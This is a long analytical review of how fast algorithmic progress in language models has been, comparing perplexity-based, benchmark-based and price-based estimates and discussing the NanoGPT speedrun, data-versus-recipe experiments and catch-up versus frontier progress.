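In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) asks whether AI could rapidly improve its own algorithms while the supply of computing hardware stayed almost constant. If past rates of algorithmic progress relied on growing compute, they would overstate what is possible in that situation. The size of this bias depends on how long researchers keep the same baseline. Davidson argues that it is probably small in AI companies' own estimates, because the companies compare new methods with recent ones.

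Davidson illustrates the reply with invented numbers. In 2025, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026, it uses new methods and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. According to the scaling curve for the 2025 methods, matching the new model would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the company reports a gain of

10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3.

To remove the effect of growing compute, a lab would train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5. The usual calculation overstates this gain, but by much less than a comparison with methods from many years earlier could.

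Gundlach and colleagues' exponents give a rough idea of the bias in a more extreme case. Suppose a company's compute grows 4.1-fold a year, and it discovers an improvement whose gain grows with compute as quickly as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM. The growth in compute would raise the measured gain by about 15% after three months and 73% after a year. Keeping the old baseline for six years would inflate the gain 27-fold. Davidson's argument is therefore convincing if companies update their baselines every few months, but Davidson is only guessing that they do.

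Frequent measurement also does not show whether researchers would have made the same discoveries without growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent improvement may look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers with limited compute could fail to recognise it. Forethought agrees that larger experiments make such improvements easier to find, but argues that this could make future progress either faster or slower. A much larger fixed compute budget might reveal many improvements that smaller runs had missed.

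Davidson calls on AI companies to publish the data needed to check the size of the bias. The most useful test would train the old and new methods at the same set of compute budgets and score them on the same text. Parallel curves would show that the gain did not depend on scale within that range, and diverging curves would show how much of the gain came from the larger budget. Including the previous year's budget would give the constant-compute gain directly, with less extrapolation. In Davidson's example, the usual calculation extends the old curve to ten times the compute of the 2025 model, while the constant-compute calculation extends it only 2.5-fold. According to Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), the companies have not yet released the data that would settle these questions.

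## A steady trend or a few jumps

A halving time of eight months is an average, so the compute needed for a given loss could have fallen a little every month, or a few changes could have produced most of the saving. Jumps would be harder to extrapolate than a steady trend, because nobody knows when the next large discovery will come.

### What counts as a jump

Here, a jump means a single change that saves at least as much compute as three years of the earlier trend. If the required compute halves every 8.4 months, it halves 4.3 times in three years, so a jump has to cut it about 20-fold. If it halves every 14.3 months, the slow end of the original confidence interval, a sixfold cut is enough.

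The saving also depends on the amount of compute. The table converts earlier estimates for the two best-known changes into years of progress. The first row comes from Ho and colleagues, and the others come from experiments and calculations by Gundlach and colleagues.

| Change | Scale | Gain | Years of progress at 8.4 months | Years of progress at 14.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10^25 FLOP | 7.2 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
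| Transformer | Small runs, easier target loss | 7.9 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Transformer | Small runs, harder target loss | 29 | 3.4 | 5.8 |
| Transformer | Compute levels of 2017 (extrapolated) | 77 | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| Chinchilla's rule | 10^19 FLOP | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinchilla's rule | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.7 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Chinchilla's rule | 10^24 FLOP | 18 | 2.9 | 5.0 |

The transformer counts as a jump in every row at the slower rate, but only with the two larger estimates at the faster rate. Chinchilla's rule counts as a jump only at 10^24 FLOP and the slower rate. Both rates include the transformer's own contribution, so neither is really the "earlier" trend, but there are too few models from before 2017 to estimate a reliable rate for those years alone.

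Whether progress looks like a steady trend or a few jumps also depends on how each change is dated. Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer in 2017, so dating by publication puts its whole gain in that year. But the earliest transformer in Ho and colleagues' dataset that was built purely for next-token prediction dates from 2018, and developers spent years scaling the design up. If the gain grows with compute, it looks much like a steady trend, because it arrives gradually as developers use the transformer for larger training runs.

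### The case for a steady trend

Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer accounts for only about 20% of the total gain from algorithms over nine years, measured in doublings. The rest includes gains from many modest improvements to training, architecture and data.

Their formula cannot show that this progress was steady, because it assumes a constant exponential rate and would produce such a rate from almost any data. Suppose the required compute stayed constant from the start of 2012 to mid-2017, fell 2,048-fold overnight, and then stayed constant until the start of 2023. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced measurements on a logarithmic scale would still show a halving every eight months.

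In a separate test for a speed-up, Ho and colleagues allowed the rate of progress to differ before and after a cutoff year. Progress was faster after all five cutoffs, from 2016 to 2020, but the difference was "very pronounced" only for the 2017 cutoff. The test has low statistical power, so it could easily have missed a moderate change.

The result for 2017 is weak evidence that the transformer caused a jump. The models published in 2017 were mostly recurrent networks, including the carefully retuned LSTMs, and a cutoff at 2018 shows only a small difference. The earlier rate is very uncertain because there are few models from before 2017, and trying five cutoffs makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance. The test also checks for a lasting change in the rate, but a jump is a sudden drop in required compute, which may not change the rate afterwards.

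Progress seems to have become slightly faster after 2018. Ho and colleagues use this to argue against the view that the transformer was the pivotal advance and later changes mattered less, since progress should then have slowed. Their argument is weaker if the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. Training budgets rose quickly after 2018, so that advantage would have kept growing even without new discoveries.

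### Byrnes's breakdown

Gundlach and colleagues' results support the case for jumps, since the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the doublings in their estimate and Chinchilla's rule for another 16%. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes builds on those results and sorts progress since 2018 into five categories:

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
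| Learning algorithm | Mixture of experts, better optimizers | Less than 10-fold beyond a well-tuned transformer |
| Longer context | Forms of attention that need less memory | Probably very important, but no figure |
| Optimizations for particular hardware | FlashAttention, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 20-fold from a crude start, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written text, text from stronger models | Large for benchmarks, small for perplexity |
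| Changes hard to express as efficiency | Training on human ratings, long reasoning | No figure |

The tenfold figure for learning algorithms is a rough guess. Byrnes allows a factor of 3 for mixture of experts, a combined factor of less than 1.5 for five smaller changes, and another factor of 2 for changes that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. A tenfold gain over about eight years means the compute needed halved every 29 months, far slower than the eight-month estimate.

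Byrnes checks this account against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. The cost fell roughly 600-fold, halving every nine months, but Byrnes suggests that this might consist of 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 2.5-fold from hardware-specific optimization and only 5-fold from better learning algorithms. Byrnes chose the last three factors to fit the total, so the example shows that this breakdown is possible but not that it is correct.

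Readers raised several objections in the comments, and Byrnes revised the post in response to some of them:

- One commenter argued that hardware-specific optimization had contributed less than 2-fold in large runs. Megatron-LM used 30% of a chip's peak speed in 2019, and large runs from 2022 to 2025 used between 38 and 55%. Byrnes accepted that much of this work only keeps utilization from falling as clusters grow.
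- The same commenter listed more than a dozen newer methods that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and put the gain from one of them, the Muon optimizer, at about 2-fold. One of that paper's authors replied that it deliberately covered only 2012 to mid-2023.
- The commenter also pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, reached the same score on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, as two model families from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that better data could explain this, because DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books.
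- Another commenter doubted that growing compute could mislead Ho and colleagues' method in the way Byrnes describes. Their dataset includes models of many sizes from each period after 2018, so if later models were no better at equal compute, the fit should find no progress.

The last objection matters most for the eight-month figure. It depends on the formula describing LSTMs and transformers equally well, but the preferred formula gives both the same scaling exponents. If transformers improve faster with scale, large recent models will do better than the formula predicts, and the fit can attribute the difference to date. The commenter also acknowledged that compute and date are strongly correlated in the data, which makes the results very noisy. The objection therefore shows that the fit contains some information about progress at equal compute, but not enough to rule out Byrnes's account.

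Byrnes wrote the post quickly and is not an expert on training language models. The low estimate for learning algorithms depends heavily on how much the untested changes add. A competition that measures many of these changes gives some evidence about this.

### A complete record: the NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The target is a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. The contest started from Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), which took 45 minutes. According to Trendshift's *Modded-NanoGPT*, a copy of the project's page, contributors may not change the training or test text. They must repeat their runs often enough to show that they did not reach the target by luck, unless their change only makes the software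 faster.

The project dates every record and publishes the code, so anyone can calculate the size of each step. These were the five largest among the first 21 records:

| Record | Date | New time (minutes) | Speedup over previous record | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | June 2024 | 31.4 | 1.43 | Better learning rate and rotary embeddings |
| 3 | October 2024 | 24.9 | 1.26 | Muon optimizer |
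| 5 | October 2024 | 15.2 | 1.47 | Four changes to the network and its starting values |
| 9 | November 2024 | 8.2 | 1.32 | New connections between layers and other changes |
| 12 | November 2024 | 5.03 | 1.43 | FlexAttention with a much longer context |

The largest step equals less than five months of progress at a halving time of 8.4 months, so none of the steps is a jump. They were still very unequal, with records 2, 5, 9 and 12 producing half of the doublings in speed between the first record and the 21st, which took 2.93 minutes. The size of a step also depends on how many changes contributors submit together. Record 5 would have been several smaller steps if they had submitted its changes separately.

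METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified 77 records up to March 2026, when the training time had fallen 31-fold to 1.43 minutes. Ideas it rated "shallow" or "moderate", such as adopting an existing library, accounted for about a 21-fold reduction, or nearly 90% of the doublings in speed. This supports the idea that many modest changes can add up to a large gain. But many of the early records applied known methods, so they show when contributors adopted an idea rather than when someone discovered it.

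In the contest's second track, entrants train a model with about 350 million parameters to a target loss of 2.92. The first record took 5.8 hours and the second took 29.3 minutes, a 12-fold speedup equal to two and a half years of progress at 8.4 months per halving. The contributor of the second record had scaled up the methods that the small track had accumulated over about eight months. The speedup is therefore nearly a jump, by the definition used here, when judged by adoption, but a long series of small steps when judged by discovery.

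The rate also depends on the starting date. A 31-fold gain in the contest's first 22 months is about 6.6-fold a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) treats the 45-minute baseline as representative of GPT-2's methods and so measures from 2019, which gives about 1.6-fold a year, or a halving every 17 months. The slower rate is more useful for comparison with the historical trend because it covers the years in which the imported methods appeared.

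Progress in the contest was uneven over time. Contributors set 19 records between early October 2024 and late January 2025, then none for almost four months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025 and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. According to Wang (2026), the AI company Recursive had lowered it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds by June 2026.

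The pattern is smoother when plotted against the number of records instead of the date. A commenter on Byrnes's post plotted record time against record number, both on logarithmic scales, and tested for a structural break, a point where two trend lines fit much better than one. The test placed the break at record 12, where the slope changed from −0.80 to −0.53. Doubling the number of records therefore cut the time by about 43% before the break and about 31% after it. The analysis therefore finds one large step followed by slower, regular progress, though counting records treats a trivial software update and a new optimizer as equal amounts of effort.

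Video-game speedruns follow a similar pattern. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) fitted a power law to the size of successive improvements in world records. Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* explains that the study used games partly because even the longest-running machine learning benchmarks had only about a dozen improvements. With so few improvements, it is hard to tell an unusual jump from ordinary variation between steps.

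There is some evidence that recent progress in the contest has also been steady relative to effort. METR (2026) found in July that the average percentage gain per contribution had stayed about the same since January 2025, and estimated that each 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of human work. The estimate is very uncertain because it comes from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's judgement of the submitted code.

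The contest measures time on fixed hardware, so faster software counts even if the number of operations stays the same. One upgrade of PyTorch, the software library that runs the training, cut the time by 8%. But Gundlach estimates that such improvements sped up training by a factor of only about 1.1 over the whole contest. The project's own figures are consistent with this estimate. By May 2025 the time had fallen 15-fold and the number of training tokens almost 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion.

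The speedrun's small scale is a more serious limitation. The contest fixes the text and roughly fixes the model's size, so it cannot measure gains from better data or from a better division of compute between parameters and text. A change that helps only in large runs would never set a record. The speedrun shows that modest improvements can add up quickly at one scale, but not whether the transformer or Chinchilla's rule caused a jump at a much larger one.

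### Retesting new optimizers

A new optimizer could plausibly produce a jump because developers can adopt it without redesigning the model. Muon is the contest's best-known example. An ordinary optimizer may change a layer's parameters much more in some directions than in others. Muon adjusts each update so that its size is nearly equal in all directions.

According to Trendshift's copy of the project page, Muon needs about 1.5 times fewer training examples than Adam, the standard optimizer, and adds less than 2% to the running time. The records are consistent with a gain of that size, since introducing Muon, improving it and dividing its extra work among the GPUs together cut the training time by a factor of 1.6. Developers later used Muon to train the much larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, which shows that it works beyond the contest but not how much compute it saves at that scale.

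In one test at a larger scale, the package of changes that included Muon appeared to give a smaller gain. In October 2024, the contest's best method was between 3.4 and 3.8 times as fast as the original baseline at 124 million parameters. Scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, the method matched GPT-2's HellaSwag score for $233, while Karpathy's baseline cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. The gain may be smaller partly because the larger test used a HellaSwag score instead of loss. According to the project page, some of the contest's methods are unlikely to work at scale.

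Tuning the older method can also remove part of a new one's apparent advantage. The speedrun's separate optimizer track counts training steps instead of time. One researcher, in a post collected by Backlist, reported that better settings alone cut the number of steps Muon needed from 3,325 to 3,250, and warned, "Weak baselines can make any idea look promising." Before this change, a new optimizer that needed 3,250 steps would have seemed 2% better than Muon, when it was only matching a well-tuned version. Differences of this size can add up to a trend, but they are far too small to count as jumps.

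In May 2026, Prime Intellect, an AI company, reported giving AI agents the same task. When the agents had to find new ideas, they could not improve on the baseline. The company then let them continue from those ideas and their own earlier work, but the human record overtook theirs, so the company ran the agents overnight once more.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

A model can gain a new ability without any jump in loss. GPT-3 became the main example because it could perform many tasks after seeing a few examples in its input, without further training. In a 2021 online debate, one participant plotted scores on the Penn Treebank (PTB) benchmark and argued that GPT-3 was only one or two years ahead of the trend. On this view, competent observers could have roughly predicted its score by extending the trend line.

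An opponent replied that nobody could have used the line to predict which abilities would appear at that score, and challenged others to find a 2018 forecast that learning from a few examples would emerge at GPT-3's size. Nobody in the exchange produced one. The defender of the trend answered that this was a much more specific question than when a model would reach GPT-3's perplexity, and cited a Google study in which human ratings of a chatbot's answers improved almost linearly as perplexity fell. The defender expected most measurable abilities to improve this way, with arithmetic as a possible exception.

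Both could be right, because loss is an average over all tokens, and a large improvement on a rare kind of token hardly affects it. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3.0 to 0.1. Its overall loss falls by 0.0003. If algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by 10% a year, that is about one day of progress. If many such skills improve at different times, each can improve suddenly while the average loss falls smoothly.

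The way a test is scored can also make gradual improvement look sudden. If an answer counts as correct only when all ten of its tokens are correct, and errors are independent, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time will answer about 11% of questions correctly. At 95% per token, it will answer about 60% correctly.

The dispute over GPT-3 has little bearing on whether algorithmic progress is steady, because GPT-3 used a design very similar to GPT-2's with far more compute. Even a sudden gain in ability would not have been an algorithmic jump. The fall in loss that OpenAI reported in 2026 is similarly hard to interpret, because it could reflect greater compute as well as better methods.

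## Holding capability fixed instead of perplexity

Since 2024, many researchers have asked how much training compute a model needs to reach a given benchmark score instead of a given perplexity. A benchmark is a scored set of questions or tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions. One reason is that developers stopped routinely reporting results on PTB and WikiText but still publish benchmark scores for most new models.

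The other reason is that developers now choose their training text much more carefully, which makes the loss on any one text a poor guide to progress. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that the older Llama 2 probably contains far more information than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 and spam from different years. Hardly anyone needs that information, so developers give up little of value by filtering out such text, even though their models then have a higher loss on it.

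In a hypothetical example, half of a test text is spam and half is clear explanation. An old model has a loss of 3.0 on both halves. A new model, trained on filtered text, has a loss of 3.3 on the spam and 2.8 on the explanations. Its average loss is 3.05, so it looks slightly worse than the old model, although it predicts the useful half better.

The rate of progress measured on a benchmark can depend heavily on the target score. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months for 88%. These halving times correspond to savings of about 3-fold and 250,000-fold a year.

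### What a benchmark score adds to the measure

A perplexity-based rate includes gains from better data only when that data helps a model predict the test text. A benchmark-based rate also includes gains from data that teaches the tested skills, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems.

Measuring progress at fixed capability usually includes the effects of post-training as well, because developers publish scores for finished models. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, get much of their advantage from this stage. Epoch AI lists an estimate by Ho and Berg that early reasoning models gave roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency on science and mathematics benchmarks. These models also use more compute for each answer, so part of the apparent reduction in training compute comes from shifting compute from training to use.

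Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can make the compute saving look even larger. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of BERT, the larger model it was distilled from, with only 3% of BERT's training compute. The usual estimates count only the small model's training, which here gives a 33-fold saving. A developer who has to train the large model first saves nothing, because training both models takes 103% of BERT's compute.

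Finally, developers can tune a model to do well on known benchmarks without improving it as much at other tasks. Test questions can also leak into the training data. Both raise the measured rate of progress without reducing the compute needed for real work.

### Crossing yearly recipes with yearly datasets

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment that measures the effects of better data and better models separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public dataset and one openly published model recipe, which includes the network design, optimizer and training settings. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets range from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more heavily filtered.

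They trained combinations of these recipes and datasets from scratch with five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. For each combination and budget, they tried several splits of the compute between parameters and text, and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same dataset. All models used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens.

Patel and Han compared models by their scores on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They could not use the loss on a fixed text because the models were trained on different datasets. The total gains in the table are compute-equivalent gains at equal OLMES scores.

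| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0 | 1.51 | 20 months |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 38 months |
| Both | About 15 | 1.57 | 18 months |

The first two totals are for 10^19 FLOP. The total for both changes follows from the yearly figure of 1.57, which Patel and Han measured by comparing the 2019 recipe and dataset directly with those of 2025.

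The gain from data was 12.0-fold, 3.2 times the 3.7-fold gain from the model recipe. Measured in doublings, as in the earlier comparisons, data accounts for about two-thirds of the sum of the two separate gains. But the product of the two gains is 44, about three times the gain from making both changes together, so the two kinds of progress overlap a great deal when measured in compute.

That seems to conflict with Patel and Han's conclusion that the gains are mostly independent. They based it on a grid of all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, where adding a model effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. Both results can be true, because effects that add in benchmark points don't have to multiply in compute. The grid is also noisier than the main comparison because they trained each combination only once.

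The result also depends on the benchmark. The Pile, a dataset from 2020, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile's 22 sources include scientific papers, code, patents and parliamentary proceedings, which probably help little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming benchmark might have ranked the two datasets differently. OLMES may also favor recent datasets, whose developers trained classifiers to pick out text that improves a model's performance. If they judged performance by tests like those in OLMES, part of the 12-fold gain comes from selecting text for this kind of test.

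Some recipes also ranked differently on loss than on benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the NeoX recipe scored lower than GPT-2's on OLMES but had a lower loss on held-out educational web pages. Patel and Han suggest that noise in the benchmark may explain this.

They consider the experiment's small scale its main limitation. GPT-3 used about 32,000 times as much training compute as their largest runs. They expect data quality to matter less in large models, which have enough capacity to learn from both good and poor text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run would have to repeat it dozens of times. This can give a worse result than training once on a larger, less strictly filtered dataset.

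The experiment probably also understates the value of work on models. According to Patel and Han, that work mainly made larger runs possible, rather than saving compute in small ones. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become too slow. A developer could not train a much larger model without techniques that prevent these problems, but the same techniques may give no gain at 10^19 FLOP, where the problems hardly arise.

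Their combined rate of 1.57-fold a year is well below the roughly threefold rate that corresponds to an eight-month halving time. Besides the small scale, they point to improvements they left out, including better tokenizers and longer contexts. They also did not test text written by experts or generated by other models. Most of their datasets are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the experiment measures how well developers chose from an existing stock of text but not how much they could gain by adding to it.

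### Stitching benchmarks together

A single benchmark is useful only for a few years. GPT-2 and much better models would all score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the strongest models get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models.

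They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2 and D is 1.5, a model with a capability of 2.5 scores 88%. On a harder benchmark with a D of 3, the same model scores 27%.

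Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. The fit puts the original GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65.

To get a rate of algorithmic progress, Ho, Denain and colleagues relate capability to training compute F by

C = k × ln F + b

where k is the capability gained from more compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). They estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. This avoids the main problem with the historical perplexity data, in which compute and methods improved together.

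Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Saving per year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

With the average k of 0.168 and a Δb of 0.297, the saving is e^1.77, or about 6-fold a year. The possible range is 1-fold, meaning no progress, to 50-fold. A smaller k implies faster progress, because if compute contributed less to the rise in capability, better methods must have contributed more. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the value from LLaMA 3.1 but had no strong reason to exclude it.

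They left out models they knew to be distilled. Adding these back, along with a family of Qwen models, lowered the central estimate only from 6-fold to 5-fold. This is some evidence that distillation does not fully explain the fast rate, though developers often do not disclose whether they used it.

Estimating k from all the models together gave a slower rate, 2.7-fold a year for models at the frontier of capability. Newer models usually have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute and tends to underestimate algorithmic progress.

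All these estimates assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues did not have enough data to test this. The selection effect that Whitfill describes could also affect comparisons of finished models.

### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an existing result. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models, for a given amount of compute.

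Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress because both models being compared exist. A researcher needs only their release dates, benchmark scores and training compute. To measure frontier progress, researchers have to extend the old methods' scaling curve to a larger model that nobody trained.

The rates of catch-up and frontier progress would be equal if the old and new curves were parallel and developers trained every model independently. Distillation makes them differ. Suppose a company trains a leading model with 10^25 FLOP. A year later, another developer distils it into a model that does equally well with only 10^24 FLOP, so catch-up progress is tenfold. But copying the leading model's answers does not give either developer a better model at 10^25 FLOP. If new methods give a twofold gain at that scale, frontier progress is only twofold.

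Catch-up can also be faster because the first developer has shown that the result is possible, and others may have learned how it was done. The rate of catch-up is most relevant to how quickly an ability spreads to developers with less compute, while the rate of frontier progress is more relevant to how quickly the best models would improve if the supply of compute stopped growing.

### Sixtyfold or sixteenfold a year

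*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) measures catch-up progress from March 2023 to September 2025. It uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, to measure capability and takes most of its compute figures from Epoch AI.

Scher set capability levels at every five points of the index. For each level, the procedure was:

1. Find the first model in the data to reach the level.
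2. Going forward in time, keep each later model that reached the level with less training compute than any model before it.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date for the models kept.

The slope of the line gives the yearly saving at that level. These are some of the results:

| Index score reached | Period | Models on the line | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
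| 10 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 3 | 70-fold |
| 20 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8 | 9-fold |
| 25 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 7 | 210-fold |
| 40 | January to September 2025 | 6 | 16-fold |
| 45 | February to September 2025 | 6 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | August to September 2025 | 2 | 2-fold |

The median across levels is 16-fold a year, or a halving time of about three months. Scher also calculated an average on a logarithmic scale, giving more weight to levels with better data. That average is 57-fold a year, rounded to 60, or a halving time of about two months.

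The median is more reliable than the weighted average, which would fall from 57-fold to about 25-fold without the single level at 45 points. The line for that level starts with Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, and Scher acknowledges that methods did not improve tenfold in that week. In reply to a commenter, Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which lowered the average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim that these two models were responsible for the result, but still considered the method unreliable because the results varied so widely.

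Missing data may also make progress look too fast. GPT-4 is the first model in the dataset at every level up to 20 points, because weaker earlier models lack either a score or a compute estimate. If one of those models reached 5 or 10 points with less compute, the lines for those levels start too high. Errors in the compute estimates also don't cancel out, because a model whose compute is underestimated can become part of the line, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out.

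The same commenter objected that developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks, and that more of the test questions have probably leaked by now. Scher accepted both as important limitations. The index also includes tests of software tool use, which few developers trained for in 2023, so it favours recent models.

Reasoning models raise a further problem because they can cost more to run. In one of Scher's examples, Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a ninth to an eleventh of the training compute, depending on how post-training is counted. But by Scher's estimate it used about seven times as many tokens to answer the index's questions, and running them cost about $38 instead of $3.40. Scher considers such costs too small to matter for judging whether a model can do something dangerous. The commenter replied that they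 do matter for work near the limit of what is economically useful.

Scher included distilled models because developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. This is reasonable for measuring how abilities spread. Another commenter pointed out that if models trained with little compute depend on distillation, somebody has to train a model with more compute first. A developer without access to a stronger model's outputs could not then make the same saving in compute.

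Ho, Denain and colleagues had already tried a similar method on their own capability scale. They got yearly savings from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and put the results in an appendix because they considered them unreliable. Scher disagreed with relegating them to an appendix, since the paper's main estimate measures the effect of compute using only 12 Llama models. The objection is fair, but it only shows that both methods have too little data.

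Scher's overall estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% confidence interval of 2 to 200. The commenter forecast about 13-fold, and both thought threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

### A best guess of tenfold

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 perplexity study, reviewed these estimates in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess was that the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, counting both pretraining and post-training, falls tenfold a year, with an 80% credible interval of 2 to 50 times. Ho treats this as a loose judgement that could easily change.

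A simple comparison in the article supports a slower rate. The open model gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, although the two models used about the same training compute. Ho uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores in other GPT models to estimate that the compute needed for a given score fell 2- to 5-fold a year.

Ho also sees a problem with a tenfold annual rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs do not seem different enough to explain that. Ho thinks the most likely explanations are better data, including text generated by other models, and improvements that help more at larger scales, but is not convinced that these add up to a millionfold gain.

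Patel and Han's experiment, published seven months later, supports the first explanation, but the gain it found from data was 12-fold in six years, far short of a million-fold. The experiment left out synthetic data, distillation and post-training, which could still have contributed much more, but nobody has measured their contribution in the same way.

### Prices and a developer's guess

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, held benchmark scores fixed and measured the price of running a model instead of the compute needed to train it. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the lowest available price per token. From 2024 to 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 per year.

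Prices can fall because companies accept smaller profits, so Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. For a given level of performance, their prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on science questions and 4.7-fold on competition mathematics. Better hardware lowers costs by about 30% a year, or 1.43-fold. Dividing by 1.43 leaves declines of about 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold a year, which the researchers attribute to better algorithms.

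This figure depends on which models are included. It is based only on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. Including all the open-weight models gives hardware-adjusted figures of 0.85 on the science questions, which would mean slightly rising costs, and 1.9 on the mathematics. The best available combinations of price and score therefore improved much faster than those of the typical model.

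A later study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), found faster price declines. The price of a given score fell 13-fold a year, a figure that includes the effects of hardware and competition. The decline slowed from a yearly rate of 75-fold just after a model first reached the score to 4.7-fold two years later. Several of Scher's lines cover only the first eight or nine months after a level was reached. If training compute follows a similar pattern, extending the rates from those lines to a full year or more would overstate catch-up progress.

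In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that improvements were shifting the scaling curve by about fourfold a year. A 2020 paper by his team had put algorithmic progress at 1.68-fold a year, but he thought it had sped up since and noted that the older figure left out hardware and more efficient use of it. The fourfold figure seems to include both, so it is closer to measuring the fall in the cost of training than the fall in the number of operations needed. Amodei did not publish the data behind it.

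### Similar rates for different quantities

The eight-month estimate, Amodei's guess and the price-based figure correspond to savings of about 2.8-fold, 4-fold and 3-fold a year, respectively. Byrnes notes that these rates are close but argues that they describe different things. The first is the saving in training compute at equal perplexity, the second in training cost at equal capability, and the third in the cost of use at equal capability.

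One decision can move these quantities in opposite directions. For example, training a smaller model on more text lowers the price of a given score but raises the training compute needed to reach it. Distillation can greatly reduce the training compute needed to reach a benchmark score, but may do little to improve perplexity on old news articles.

Even identical estimates may measure separate gains, in which case they should be multiplied, not treated as confirmation of each other. Epoch AI also lists an informal estimate from Anthropic that post-training improves efficiency threefold a year. If pretraining also improved efficiency threefold a year and the two gains were independent, the combined rate would be ninefold a year, close to Anson Ho's best guess.

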